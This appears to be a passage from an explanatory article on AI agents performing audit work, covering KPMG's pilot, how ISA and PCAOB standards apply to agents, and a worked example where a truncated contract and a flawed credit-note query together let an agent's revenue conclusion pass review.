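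KPMG plans to extend the project to 20 more companies. Even if the agents made no serious mistakes in those audits, the 95% upper bound on the rate of audits with such mistakes would be about 14%. Seeding errors in each set of files would provide far more information with little extra work. KPMG's Cath Burnet said that the technology couldn't yet handle thousands of audits and that many companies' data wasn't clean enough.

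KPMG says that its system logs every interaction between an agent and a document, with the time and the action. Such a log can show whether the agent opened a contract, but to show whether the contract was truncated, it would also have to keep the text that reached the model. Some clients need more persuading, since Sky News Arabia cites a survey in which 23% of audit committee chairs at large companies had only limited confidence in the use of AI in audits.

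### What the standards require

The existing standards apply to an agent's work, although most of them predate such agents. The first three in the table are international, and the other three are the PCAOB's.

| Standard | What it requires | Consequence for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISQM 1 | The firm runs a system of quality management, which includes suitable technology and monitoring | The firm has to know that the agent works and keep checking |
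| ISA 220 (Revised) | The engagement partner takes overall responsibility for quality and for direction, supervision and review | The partner can't pass responsibility to the agent or its supplier |
| ISA 230 | The file lets an experienced auditor from outside the audit understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions | The workpaper identifies the items tested, not just the result |
| AS 1105 | The auditor obtains sufficient appropriate evidence and checks that information from the company is accurate and complete | A listing needs a control total before the agent relies on it |
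| AS 1201 | Supervisors evaluate whether the team did the work, met its objectives and reached supported conclusions | A reviewer needs the evidence as well as the summary |
| AS 1215 | The file shows the work done, who did it and who reviewed it, and the firm keeps it for seven years | Records may have to outlast the model that produced them |

ISA 220 also explicitly warns auditors about automation bias. It defines the engagement team as people, so the agent is a technological resource, not a junior colleague. The standard doesn't specify how many of an agent's 1,240 results a partner or manager should check. *AI related risks in audit*, published by the accountancy body ACCA, stresses that the firm and the partner remain fully responsible under the British versions of ISQM 1 and ISA 220.

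Documentation is less settled, as neither ISA 230 nor AS 1215 mentions prompts or tool logs. In the FRC's examples, the audit file records that the team used a tool and how the output affected its work, while the firm keeps the remaining documentation about the tool centrally. That may suit a tool that highlights parts of board minutes. But when an agent performs the test itself, the queries and counts are part of the procedure and should be in the audit file, because an outside auditor could hardly understand the work without them.

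According to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the ISAs, published the first of four guides on AI tools in November 2026. The guide explains how ISQM 1 and ISA 220 apply and adds no new requirements. Later guides will cover the firm's work before it deploys a tool, supervision on individual audits, and monitoring afterwards. In August the board also proposed changes to three standards on audit procedures and evidence, including a new definition of audit evidence.

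The PCAOB has been less specific. Hood (2026) reported in September, in *PCAOB's Logothetis*, that the board's chair, Jim Logothetis, believes AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job. Earlier in the year, the board had asked for comments on its priorities, and George Botic, a board member and former acting chair, specifically invited views on whether audit standards need updating for AI (Mondaq, 2026, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*). The board revised its standard-setting and research agendas after the consultation (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

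*PCAOB AI audit standards*, a page by the audit software company Fieldguide, describes the board's position as being that the auditor's responsibility is unchanged, and whether there will be AI-specific guidance is still open. For now, firms have to work from the general standards, including QC 1000, the PCAOB's new standard on a firm's quality control. *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000* (Hagy, 2026) gives its effective date as 15 December 2026. Logothetis has asked for comments on which of the standard's requirements may be unnecessary.

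### Two failures that agree

A workpaper can appear to meet these requirements and still be wrong, particularly if one failure seems to confirm another. Suppose Wexcombe sells valves to a distributor in March on five invoices of £180,000 each including VAT, or £750,000 in total before VAT. As in the earlier example of a cut-off passage, clause 9 of the contract lets the distributor return unsold valves within 180 days. Wexcombe's directors expect nearly all of them back, so almost none of the £750,000 should count as revenue for the year.

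The agent retrieves a passage that ends just before the right of return. It finds delivery notes dated in March, correctly cites paragraph 31 of IFRS 15 and concludes that the distributor obtained control before the year end. The distributor has 120 days to pay, so the lack of a payment by June isn't an exception. The distributor has also correctly confirmed that it owed £900,000 at 31 March.

The firm's procedure includes a second test for sales that customers later reverse. The agent searches for credit notes issued to the distributor between April and June with an amount above zero. Wexcombe's ledger contains five, all issued in June when the distributor returned the valves, but it records credit notes as negative amounts, so the search returns nothing.

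The reviewer now sees no right of return in the contract and no returns in the ledger. The citation passes every mechanical check. Text was extracted from every page of the contract, and the clause numbers have no gaps. The log contains a query for credit notes above zero, which looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know how the ledger stores them. The reviewer approves the workpaper, and revenue is overstated by more than the £600,000 materiality threshold.

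The agent's search for credit notes fails every time on this ledger, so the second test adds no protection. A reviewer who assumed that the two tests failed independently, each 5% of the time, would wrongly expect both to miss the same problem only once in 400 cases. A person who read clause 9 in the original contract would find the right of return, and a search by document type, without an amount, would find the five credit notes.
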